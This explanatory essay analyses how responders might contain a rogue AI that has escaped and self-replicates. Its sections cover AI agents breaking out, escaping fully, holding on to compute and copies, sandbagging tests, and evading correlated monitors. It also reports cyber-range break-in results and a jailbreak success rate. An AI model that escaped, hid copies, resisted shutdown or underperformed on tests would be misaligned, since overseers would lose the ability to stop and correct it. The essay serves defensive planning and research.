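# Responding to an AI threat: catching every copy or stopping the dangerous few

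## The question and the terms it uses

When an AI system becomes a threat, responders can try to find and shut down every running copy, or they can concentrate on the few systems able to do great harm and tolerate the rest. This choice determines whether governments, AI developers and computer-security teams spend their effort guarding a small number of large data centres or searching a very large number of ordinary machines.

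The right response depends heavily on where the AI is running. If the danger lies in a few frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time, they may run in data centres whose owners and addresses are known, where staff monitor them and somebody can cut the power. The danger may instead come from many AI systems running on private computers, on servers rented under false names and on botnets, which are networks of devices hijacked and controlled without their owners' knowledge. Some of the software may be obfuscated code, written or rewritten to make its purpose hard to recognise, which means investigators cannot simply look for a familiar file.

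*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats both situations as possible outcomes of the same emergency, which begins with a rogue AI, a system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and outside their control. If responders are lucky, they find it in a limited number of data centres, which are technically fairly simple to shut off. But many copies may already be running on consumer hardware or a botnet, and tracking them down could be "effectively impossible".

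### From training run to running copy

A developer trains a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well on huge quantities of text and other data. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and it needs far less hardware than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train and only a few to run. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

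Although a training run on that scale is hard to hide, the files of weights it produces can be hidden easily. There is always more than one, because developers train a frontier model on many chips at once, with each group of chips holding its own set of the weights, and save intermediate versions as they go. Partly for this reason, Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. A developer could destroy every file and still be unable to prove it to a rival government.

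The sense of "copy" that matters most to a responder is one running instance of a model together with the software that lets it act, for example by sending messages or executing commands. One model can have millions of copies. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and needs eight to load a model once. It can then load the model 12,500 times, and if each loaded set of weights handles 100 conversations or tasks at once, 1.25 million copies are running. A country with only five frontier models could therefore have several million copies of them at work.

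The number of copies is also a poor guide to how hard they are to stop. A million copies in one company's data centres can be easier to stop than ten copies on ten strangers' laptops, because the million share a chokepoint, a place where a few people can cut off many copies at once.

Some agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can even multiply without anyone moving the weights. The essay *Personality self-replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a small set of text files and an open-source program that calls a language model to do the thinking. Such an agent can reproduce by copying only the text files, but it depends more on outside resources. If all the copies call a model that one company hosts, that company can stop them by refusing the calls, provided it can tell which calls are theirs.

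That remedy is not available for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The developer cannot recall it and has no reliable count of the copies. Barnett distinguishes weights that have reached a limited group, where the authorities might still step in, from weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even with the limited group, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had passed the weights on.

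Hijacked devices could then supply the hardware. Criminals have long used botnets for ordinary cyberattacks. Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a botnet of AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* mentions household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, which tend to have poor security.

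### Four things a response can catch

A response to an AI threat has four possible targets between the start of training and the harm itself: the training run, the stored weights, the running copies and the harmful acts. Whether the response has to catch every instance of its target depends on which target it is.

In a hypothetical case, a company trains one model at one site and sells access to it, with 200,000 copies running on a normal day. An employee sells the weights to an outsider, who stores the file on three drives and starts forty copies on rented machines. Two of the forty break into a hospital's records, while the other thirty-eight write advertisements.

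If the target is training runs, responders have only one site to watch, but the run ended months ago, so closing the site now would only prevent a successor. If the target is stored weights, responders need to find every file, because a single remaining drive is enough to start forty more copies next year. If the target is running copies, the company can stop its own 200,000 in an afternoon, but none of those has hurt anybody. Responders would have to search for the outsider's forty, and if they find only thirty-nine, the one they missed may be one of the two intruders. If the target is harmful acts, the hospital can stop both intruders' attacks by repairing the flaw in its network, but all forty copies will still be running. Whether that is good enough depends on what the two could try next.

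Barnett argues for acting at the earliest point because training is much easier to restrain than inference. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters of chips that could run it. The argument about hardware is strong, but acting early also means guessing, since Barnett concedes that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before its developer has trained it. A hospital that blocks an intrusion doesn't face this uncertainty, but it has much less time to act.

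### Where the threat comes from

A responder also needs to know whether anybody is behind the copies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) is an experimental study of replicators, which are AI agents that can set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help. It distinguishes between people who deploy replicators deliberately and replicators that spread on their own initiative. One can add a third source, the misuse of a released model by many unconnected people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe this risk in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would lower the barriers to causing a catastrophe.

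These differences affect which responses work. A person who deploys an agent can be arrested, but until then can restart whatever responders shut down. Such people may well exist. The essay *On the Loose* reports meetings with some, a few of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-supporting agents, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation cannot be unsafe. When thousands of people misuse an open-weight model, removing copies achieves little, because each user can download the file again. If a system is acting on its own, there is no accomplice to arrest and nobody who can call it off.

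Experts disagree about whether that last category has any members yet. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in the Business Standard story that the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 "did exactly what they were trained to do" in badly secured test environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for one of those cases in a limited sense. He told Scientific American that the behaviour went far beyond what the developer intended, which is different from a model forming malicious goals of its own. The dispute over motive is secondary for someone trying to end an attack. *On the Loose* points out that an agent doesn't need to be conscious to hold on to its computing power, money and copies, and may do so just because losing them would interfere with a long task.

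A description of what the system has managed to do is more useful in an emergency. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration, and worries that people who blur them will overreact to some incidents and underreact to others. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system through technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and insider infiltration are hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

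The distinction between breaking out and full escape matters most for choosing between the two aims. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and entered the network of the AI company Hugging Face. The weights never left OpenAI's machines, so *On the Loose* can say that somebody could have pulled the plug as a last resort. After a full escape, nobody could do that, because the weights would not be in any single place and the agents would pay for their own computing. Insider infiltration, if the term has its plain meaning, would need no escape, because the system would abuse access an organisation had given it. A search for unauthorised copies would find nothing, so defenders could only catch the harmful acts.

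### The case for every copy and the case for the dangerous few

People who think a response must catch every copy base their argument on what a single surviving copy could do. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, recounts an exercise in Washington, D.C. based on AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The AI openly went rogue. The players agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few scattered computers. Most of the players concluded that they had lost.

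An exercise like this records its players' judgement and cannot show what a real system would do. It also assumed a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. According to the post, the outcome seems to depend on the opposition the surviving AI faces, and the players had switched off every other AI that might have competed with it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that once a system can replicate reliably, shutting down servers no longer works, and the copies best at avoiding detection displace the others. If so, a clean-up that removes nearly every copy leaves the ones that are hardest to find, and those then multiply. This argument assumes that copies differ from one another and pass on their differences, which identical duplicates of a fixed file would not do. In the Business Standard story, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit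 concerned with risks from new technologies, makes the simpler point that developers "can't unplug" an AI that rents its own hardware.

Those who would focus on the dangerous few reply that the ability to spread is separate from the ability to do great harm. Barnett, though pessimistic about recalling a dangerous model, accepts that some self-spreading systems might travel widely while being far from capable of large-scale harm. *Personality self-replicators* predicts roughly the kind of trouble that computer viruses cause, and describes an existential threat from such agents as unlikely. Societies live with computer viruses even though nobody has ever deleted them all.

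Cost also supports this side of the argument. Running another copy of most software costs almost nothing, but each additional copy of a large model needs chips and electricity, which *On the Loose* calls the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, goes further in the Business Standard story, saying that today's most capable models need massive data centres just to run, so very little hardware in the world could host an escaped one. This seems to conflict with Barnett's estimate of a few GPUs, but the two are easier to reconcile if Thickstun means the service that a company provides to all its customers and Barnett means a single copy. A lone survivor would then need only a modest, though still costly, cluster, while a large population would need a great deal of hardware, which somebody might notice was missing. Suspicion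 of motives also plays a part. One expert quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the company's warning about botnets.

Both camps could accept the same facts and still disagree about how much harm the most capable missed copy could do before anyone found it. Catching ninety-nine copies in a hundred would be a very good result against an agent that sends spam from a hijacked television box, but a failure against a superintelligence if the one missed copy could do unlimited harm.

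Containment means keeping the number and reach of a rogue AI's copies low enough that they cannot do the harm people fear. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes it from neutralisation, the complete elimination of the threat, and holds that containment alone is enough for recovery to begin, although recovery would be much easier with the rogue system gone. Containment would be hard to maintain because a rogue AI in hiding would probably not reveal itself, and responders would be strongly tempted to restore what they had disconnected. The only sure way to maintain it would be to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely, which would be extremely costly.

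## Deciding which AI systems have to be stopped

Whether responders can live with a few missed copies depends on what those copies can do, so they need a definition of a dangerous system before they start looking. Barnett offers a broad one, under which a system is "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four criteria:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially help to develop a system that could;
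- somebody could modify it to cause such harm;
- somebody could modify it to help develop a system that could.

Suppose a government surveys the models running on its territory and finds one that could plan and carry out an attack on the national power grid. If direct harm were the only criterion, the government would have to stop only that model. If the criterion also covered models that could help build dangerous ones, it would include a research model that has never attacked anything but could do most of the work of designing and training a model to attack the grid. Barnett includes such helpers because a model that can automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running.

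If modifiable systems count, the list also includes any open-weight model that refuses to help with attacks but would stop refusing after a little more training, along with every downloaded copy of it. The fourth criterion adds programming models that someone could modify to do AI research, which makes the list hard to limit. Barnett's short statement of this criterion omits the word "substantially" and, read literally, would cover almost any model that can write code. A narrower version later in the paper covers only models that could automate AI research well enough to lead to a dangerous system, or that someone could modify to do so.

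Even the narrower version leaves open how much modification counts. With enough computing power, a developer can retrain almost any model to do almost anything, and the danger then comes more from the computing power than from the model. A workable rule would have to set a limit on the computing power it assumes, such as what a small group could use in a month on rented chips, but Barnett does not give one.

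The list's breadth suits Barnett's purpose of telling governments what they should not let anyone train. In an emergency, investigators using the same list could end up pursuing programming assistants while the grid attacker was still running. Responders need an order of priority, which depends in large part on how the harm grows with the number of copies.

### One copy, many copies or a successor

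Some systems would be dangerous even as a single copy, because completing one task would be enough to cause serious harm. If a model could design a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, a second copy would add little danger, since an attacker needs the design only once. Stopping 90% of the copies would then reduce the danger by much less than 90%.

Other systems are dangerous only in large numbers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers a criminal who has technical skill but not enough people to do the work. AI agents remove that limit, and even a low success rate is profitable when each attempt costs little. Suppose each copy attacks 20 targets a day and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. One copy breaks in about once every 50 days, while 10,000 copies break in 200 times a day. Removing nine copies in ten cuts that to 20 a day, which is well worth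 doing even though a thousand copies are still running.

When an AI system could build a stronger successor, the number of copies matters less than what they have had time to finish. If responders remove every copy after the new model is complete, they are too late to prevent it. Barnett expects strong incentives to develop such systems anyway, partly because the danger of automating AI research is less obvious than the danger of a system that can do harm immediately. Responders may be able to detect the attempt even when they can't see the copies, because a frontier-sized training run is hard to hide, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

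Systems can spread widely and still be too weak for large-scale harm, which is harder than spreading. A copy that only needs somewhere to run can choose the worst-defended machine it finds and try another if the break-in fails. Shutting down a power grid requires getting past the operator's defenses and understanding the equipment well enough to do lasting damage. A model small enough for a household device will also usually be much weaker than the best models of its day. But an agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere becomes more capable as soon as it switches to a better one.

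### Whether one hidden survivor is enough

Most players in the Washington exercise thought the surviving superintelligence would outmanoeuvre everybody else by hacking, manipulating people, or using some method none of them would ever think of.

This conclusion holds only if a copy survives on hardware that can run it, is clever enough to turn a small foothold into a large one, goes unnoticed while it does so, and meets no opponent of similar ability. The claim about cleverness rests on the players' assertion that a superintelligence would find a method they could not think of. They may be right, but the same assertion would rule out any defence, so it doesn't help a responder choose between defences.

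The premise about hardware is the easiest to examine. Models do better on many hard tasks when they can run for longer, so an escaped system that is cut off from data centres is in practice weaker than it was when it escaped. Barnett suggests that if a model is dangerous only when it runs with a great deal of computing power, perhaps only large clusters could supply that power, and governments could already be monitoring those clusters.

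Slowness alone is a milder handicap, because a patient attacker could wait for a slow system to finish. In British tests reported in December 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into a well-defended simulated network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the model's own processing accounted for most of that time, the attack would take between six and seven days on hardware a tenth as fast.

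The survivor would also have conflicting needs. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, lists them as hiding, improving itself, and gathering money, allies and computing power. A large training run would make the AI stronger but easier to notice. Without one, it would have no advantage over the other AIs it would have to beat. The essay calls these tasks mutually exclusive, which seems too strong, because a system could hide for years and train later. The essay also describes how the AI could get around the problem by finding a billionaire who shares its desire for power. A rich partner could buy chips openly, and sellers would have little reason to ask what they were for.

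All of this hinders an AI that has to build up its power gradually. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* distinguishes this from an early attack by a system that is superhuman at a few things, such as hacking, but not broadly superintelligent. Such a system might attack through existing infrastructure or flaws in weapon systems. It would not need years in hiding, but it would have to be able to do decisive harm from the start, and developers have a chance to test for that ability before the system escapes.

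Defenders can also use their own AI systems. A company whose model escapes still has the model, and can run thousands of copies for every one that a surviving rogue copy can run. The newsletter post about the Washington exercise mentions a similar idea, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, AI systems that reliably share people's aims can compete for control as effectively as a rogue AI, and the side with more resources should win.

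That argument depends heavily on the word "reliably". If the escaped copy went rogue because of a flaw in the model, the defenders' thousands of copies have the same flaw. The defenders could switch to a different developer's model, but it might be weaker. They also have to know that they have an opponent. An AI in hiding can strike first, and the defenders can't do the same to it, however many systems they own.

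*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI in finance, argues that AI monitors built on the same underlying model share its blind spots. Suppose ten monitors each miss one attack in five. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss the same attack about once in ten million attacks, but if their errors coincide completely, all ten will miss one attack in five. The paper also concludes that defensive AI helps with recoverable losses, but helps with irreversible ones only if defenders use it for prevention.

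Equally strong AI on both sides does not guarantee a stalemate either, because in some fields attack may be easier than defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and says that AI may tilt the balance further. The newsletter post also raises the worry that if safety depends on having stronger AI than any survivor, people might have to keep building more powerful systems indefinitely in case one is still hiding.

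This dispute seems to depend mostly on what the survivor can do when it goes into hiding and whether defenders have trustworthy systems of similar strength. If the survivor can already do irreversible harm with the hardware it has, responders have to find every copy. If it has to grow first, it risks exposure at each step, and defenders who have kept trustworthy AI running have a reasonable chance against it. The players in Washington had switched theirs off. No test result discussed here shows that a system available in December 2026 could do civilisation-wide damage from a few hidden computers. The single-survivor argument is therefore more convincing as a reason for care with future systems than as a description of present ones.

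### What the simulated company networks measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests an ability relevant to these premises by building simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and instructing AI models to break into them.

The Last Ones is a range that represents a small, weakly defended company. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among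 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems once somebody had obtained access to the network. The range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

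The institute then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes three separately administered sections, for corporate work, management and research. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on the machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. The task was to gain administrative control of the research section.

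AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier cyber ranges.

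These results help identify which systems to stop, but they aren't conclusive. Many of the ways an AI could cause large-scale harm would involve breaking into networks, including seizing hardware to run more copies. Taking over one company's research network is still far from a catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports AISI's view that the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Barnett's plan uses a different category from OpenAI's. It would let people keep running existing models, on the premise that none is yet catastrophically dangerous. The Astra results don't refute that premise, but they make it harder to take for granted.

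A cyber range also tests very little of what Barnett's criteria about helping to build dangerous systems cover, because a model could fail every simulated break-in and still be an excellent AI researcher. Barnett says that nobody currently knows how to measure whether a system could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development on its own, and that it is difficult in general to estimate risk from benchmark results.

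### Errors in both directions

A test can put a harmless system on the list or leave a dangerous one off it, and Zero Energy has features that could cause either error. It was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it worked badly with the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

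Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results shouldn't be read as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Nor do they show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports Haigh as saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. A copy that needs only somewhere to run could use any of those networks, but if it needs to get into one particular company, that company's network may not be among them.

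AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks disabled. Whether that overstates the danger depends on who is running the model. Members of the public have to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the refusals, and an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to get through eventually. The tests without safeguards are more relevant to someone who has stolen the weights, because a thief can try to train the refusals away.

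Tests can also fail to elicit an ability that a model has. One common reason is that the tester stops too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave up to 12 models much larger budgets than testers normally allow, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They plotted each model's score against the tokens it had used and asked whether the curve was still climbing when the budget ran out. Their measure of the remaining climb was

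(score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which gives the percentage points a model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. A model that scored 57% at half the budget and 60% at the full budget would be on course to gain about ten more points. McFadyen and colleagues counted anything below one point as weak growth.

On a set of 71 short hacking challenges, even a generous budget of 50 million tokens was too small to reach the limits of any of the ten models tested. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the two that levelled off, the older one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. A tester who checked only whether the curve was flat would have missed this difference.

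No simple correction will work, because the effect of a larger token budget varies so much between subjects. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 points on a set of research-level mathematics problems, while a far larger increase added 0.3 points on a set of medical questions. Newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, so tests with a fixed small budget may underestimate the most capable systems by more each year, and those are the systems a responder most needs to judge correctly.

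An assessment of a system can also go out of date quickly. In AISI's April evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete a second range called Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer version of the model later solved both ranges from start to finish. AISI had cautioned in April that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computing parts of the range.

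Whether a system counts as dangerous can also depend on who tests it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in tests on real software and hardware, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. A rule listing every system that can pass the hardest available test would therefore include GPT-6 Astra if officials used AISI's range and exclude it if they used Irregular's challenges. Officials who looked only at Zero Energy might also conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol is harmless, although it solved between 14% and 17% of Irregular's challenges at each level below "Elite".

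Giving a model more tokens would not expose every hidden ability. AISI said that better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results. A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would be even harder to catch, since its score might stay low however many tokens it was given.

Governments may recognise a threshold only after a system has crossed it, so Barnett's advice to act early is persuasive for systems that could do irreversible harm as single copies. Missing one of these could be worse than many false alarms. But if governments acted early against every system, defenders would lose AI systems they need, and investigators would waste time on models that could do little damage. The strength of evidence needed also depends on where a system runs. Pausing a suspicious model in one company's data centres is fairly easy to reverse, so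 weak evidence might justify it, but searching thousands of private machines requires much better evidence.

Any such list will also need frequent revision. In internal evaluations in 2025, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. Haigh now puts the lag at four to six months and expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A responder can stop Astra today by going to OpenAI, but that will not work for an open-weight equivalent.

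## Working out how many copies a response can afford to miss

Once a dangerous model is running on machines that nobody has listed, a search will probably miss some of the copies. The share that responders have to catch depends on how the harm relates to the number of copies left. A single surviving copy may be enough to cause a catastrophe, or the surviving copies may multiply until there are enough to cause one. The harm may also grow in proportion to the computing power the copies control, or begin only when that power passes a threshold.

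### When a single miss is fatal

Suppose N copies are running and responders catch each one with probability d, independently of the others. The chance of catching them all is d multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of missing at least one is

1 − d^N.

If responders catch each copy with probability d = 0.999, they miss one in a thousand on average. With 3 copies, the chance that at least one gets away is 0.3%. With 1,000 copies and the same search, it is 63%. To hold that risk to 1% with 1,000 copies, responders can miss only about one copy in 100,000 on average. The acceptable miss rate is roughly the acceptable risk of any copy escaping divided by N, the number of copies.

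As with AI monitors, a second search helps a lot only if its errors are independent of the first one's. If they are, and the second search also misses one copy in a thousand, the chance of missing at least one of the 1,000 copies falls from 63% to about 0.1%.

Copies of one model are probably not caught or missed independently, because they share weights, software and behavior. Imagine that a search for 1,000 copies catches 99.9% of them on average. If the copies are identical and one test detects either all of them or none, the chance of any miss is only 0.1%, though a miss would mean missing every copy. If instead the search always finds 999 copies but never finds the last, because somebody has disguised it, the average is still 99.9% but a miss is certain. So for the same average, responders who must catch every copy should prefer identical copies to varied ones.

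*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the same problem with people in place of copies. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes and to solve global problems together, people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

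Bostrom imagines an atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Devastating civilisation with it would probably take hundreds of people, each bombing a city. A single group could do it with a pathogen able to kill billions after one release. When one person or group is enough, Bostrom argues, reducing the number willing to act doesn't prevent devastation unless that number reaches zero. The same reasoning applies to AI copies if any one of them could do the damage alone.

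Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. That warning is understandable, because reaching zero might require extensive surveillance. Bostrom's example is a device with cameras and microphones that everybody wears around the neck, with software and officials monitoring the recordings. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's GDP. The loss of privacy would matter far more than the money, and having to guarantee that no computer anywhere was running a forbidden model would push governments toward similar surveillance.

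International cooperation is also harder when every copy counts. Economists call protection of this kind a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasted it with goods for which contributions simply add up and with "best-shot" goods, for which only the largest contribution counts. In a correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as

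X = min xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount of the good that the whole community gets. If nineteen countries catch every copy on their territory and a twentieth does not look, all twenty are still exposed.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security. When contributions add up, a system becomes more reliable as more people share responsibility for it. Under the weakest-link rule it becomes less reliable, because a larger group is likely to include somebody who finds the effort more burdensome. A worldwide search for fatal copies would therefore get harder with each country that had to take part. Developing a test that recognises the model is closer to a best-shot good, since one competent laboratory could do it for everybody.

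Free riding may be a smaller problem than this suggests. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) confirmed the prediction that people shirk least under the weakest-link rule. But a government willing to search may still be bad at it. Many real problems follow a softer "weaker-link" rule, under which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) include computer viruses among their examples of goods that follow such softened rules.

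### When the copies multiply

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* claims that when agents spread by themselves, "every copy must be disabled". This overstates what responders have to do if they only need the population to shrink.

Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy would make if nobody interfered, and let c be the share of copies that responders stop before they have made any. Each generation is then R(1 − c) times as large as the one before. It shrinks when that figure is below one, which means

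c > 1 − 1/R.

If each copy would make two others, responders have to stop more than half of the copies. If each would make five, they have to stop more than 80%, and if each would make twenty, more than 95%. Epidemiologists use the term "epidemic threshold" for the point at which each case produces exactly one more. Below that threshold, an outbreak dies out even if responders miss some cases.

In practice responders are more likely to know how the population changes from day to day. If T is its doubling time in days, an undisturbed population grows at a continuous rate of ln 2 ÷ T, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. With r for the rate of removal, the population shrinks when

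r > ln 2 ÷ T.

For a doubling time of four days, the threshold is 0.173 per day, or about 16% of the existing copies shut down every day. The percentage is slightly lower than the rate because fewer copies remain to shut down as the day goes on. A doubling time of one day would require shutting down 50% a day, and a doubling time of a month only a little over 2%.

If responders exceed the threshold by only a small margin, clearing the copies takes a long time. Starting from 10,000 copies that double every four days, responders who removed 20% a day would need about six months to bring the expected number down to one. At 50% a day, they would need about 18 days. If they stopped with ten copies left and nothing else had changed, there would be 10,000 again in forty days. Responders who want to end the search for good therefore have to remove every copy, unless they can also close off the ways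 the copies spread.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive an equivalent condition from population biology:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

Here N is the number of AI systems in the population and dN/dt is its rate of change. Each system tries to add others over a period of length τ and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ systems on average, and a fraction μ of the population disappears during each period. The population grows only if κq is greater than μ. For example, if one attempt in ten succeeds and each success adds two systems, the population will shrink if it loses more than 20% per period.

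The result changes if the systems work together, because a larger group may succeed more often. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 succeeds in 10% of its joint attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks. They assume that each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by a little over 2%. A group of about 463 would then reach the required 20%, and any larger group would grow.

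This would help responders. If they cut a population of 1,000 to 400, it would keep declining at the ordinary rate of loss without further special effort. But nobody has measured such a critical size for AI agents that copy themselves, and Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for discussion. The model also doesn't account for any shortage of machines for the agents to take over.

### How internet worms test the formula

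Worms are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, and they offer the best-studied test of these conditions. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a study published in 2003, simulated what it would have taken to contain it. Their model of an unopposed worm is

di/dt = βi(1 − i),

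where i is the infected share of all vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which one infected machine would infect others if all of them were still clean. The factor (1 − i) slows the spread as clean targets run out.

Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. About 360,000 of the 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so an infected machine found a new victim roughly every 20 minutes. Moore and colleagues first tested blacklisting, in which every other machine ignores traffic from an address once defenders know it is infected. They counted a defence as fully effective if it held infection to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks. Blacklisting met that standard only when defenders reacted in less than 20 minutes. This matches the threshold, because a machine cut off within 20 minutes infects fewer than one other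 on average.

Filtering by content allowed a much slower reaction, of up to two hours. Defenders identify a signature, a recognisable stretch of the worm's code, and block every message that contains it. One signature stops all identical copies, including those on machines nobody has found. A worm that rewrites its code as it spreads removes this advantage. In the extreme case, defenders would need a new signature for each infected machine, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting.

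These results assumed that every machine on the internet took part in the defence. Moore and colleagues then supposed that only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, which covered 99.7% of the paths between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as fast as Code-Red still infected at least 18% of the machines within a day, however quickly the defenders reacted. The threshold helps to explain this, because filtering leaves infected machines running, and each could infect nearly 700 others in a day if nothing were blocked. With R at 700, defenders would have to block more than 99.85% of attempts, which is almost as demanding as blocking them all.

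Which networks filtered traffic mattered more than how many did. When more than 5,000 customer networks were filtered at their edge, even a worm no faster than Code-Red infected more than 10% of machines. When the 40 best-connected networks did the filtering, it infected less than 5%, because so much of other networks' traffic passes through them.

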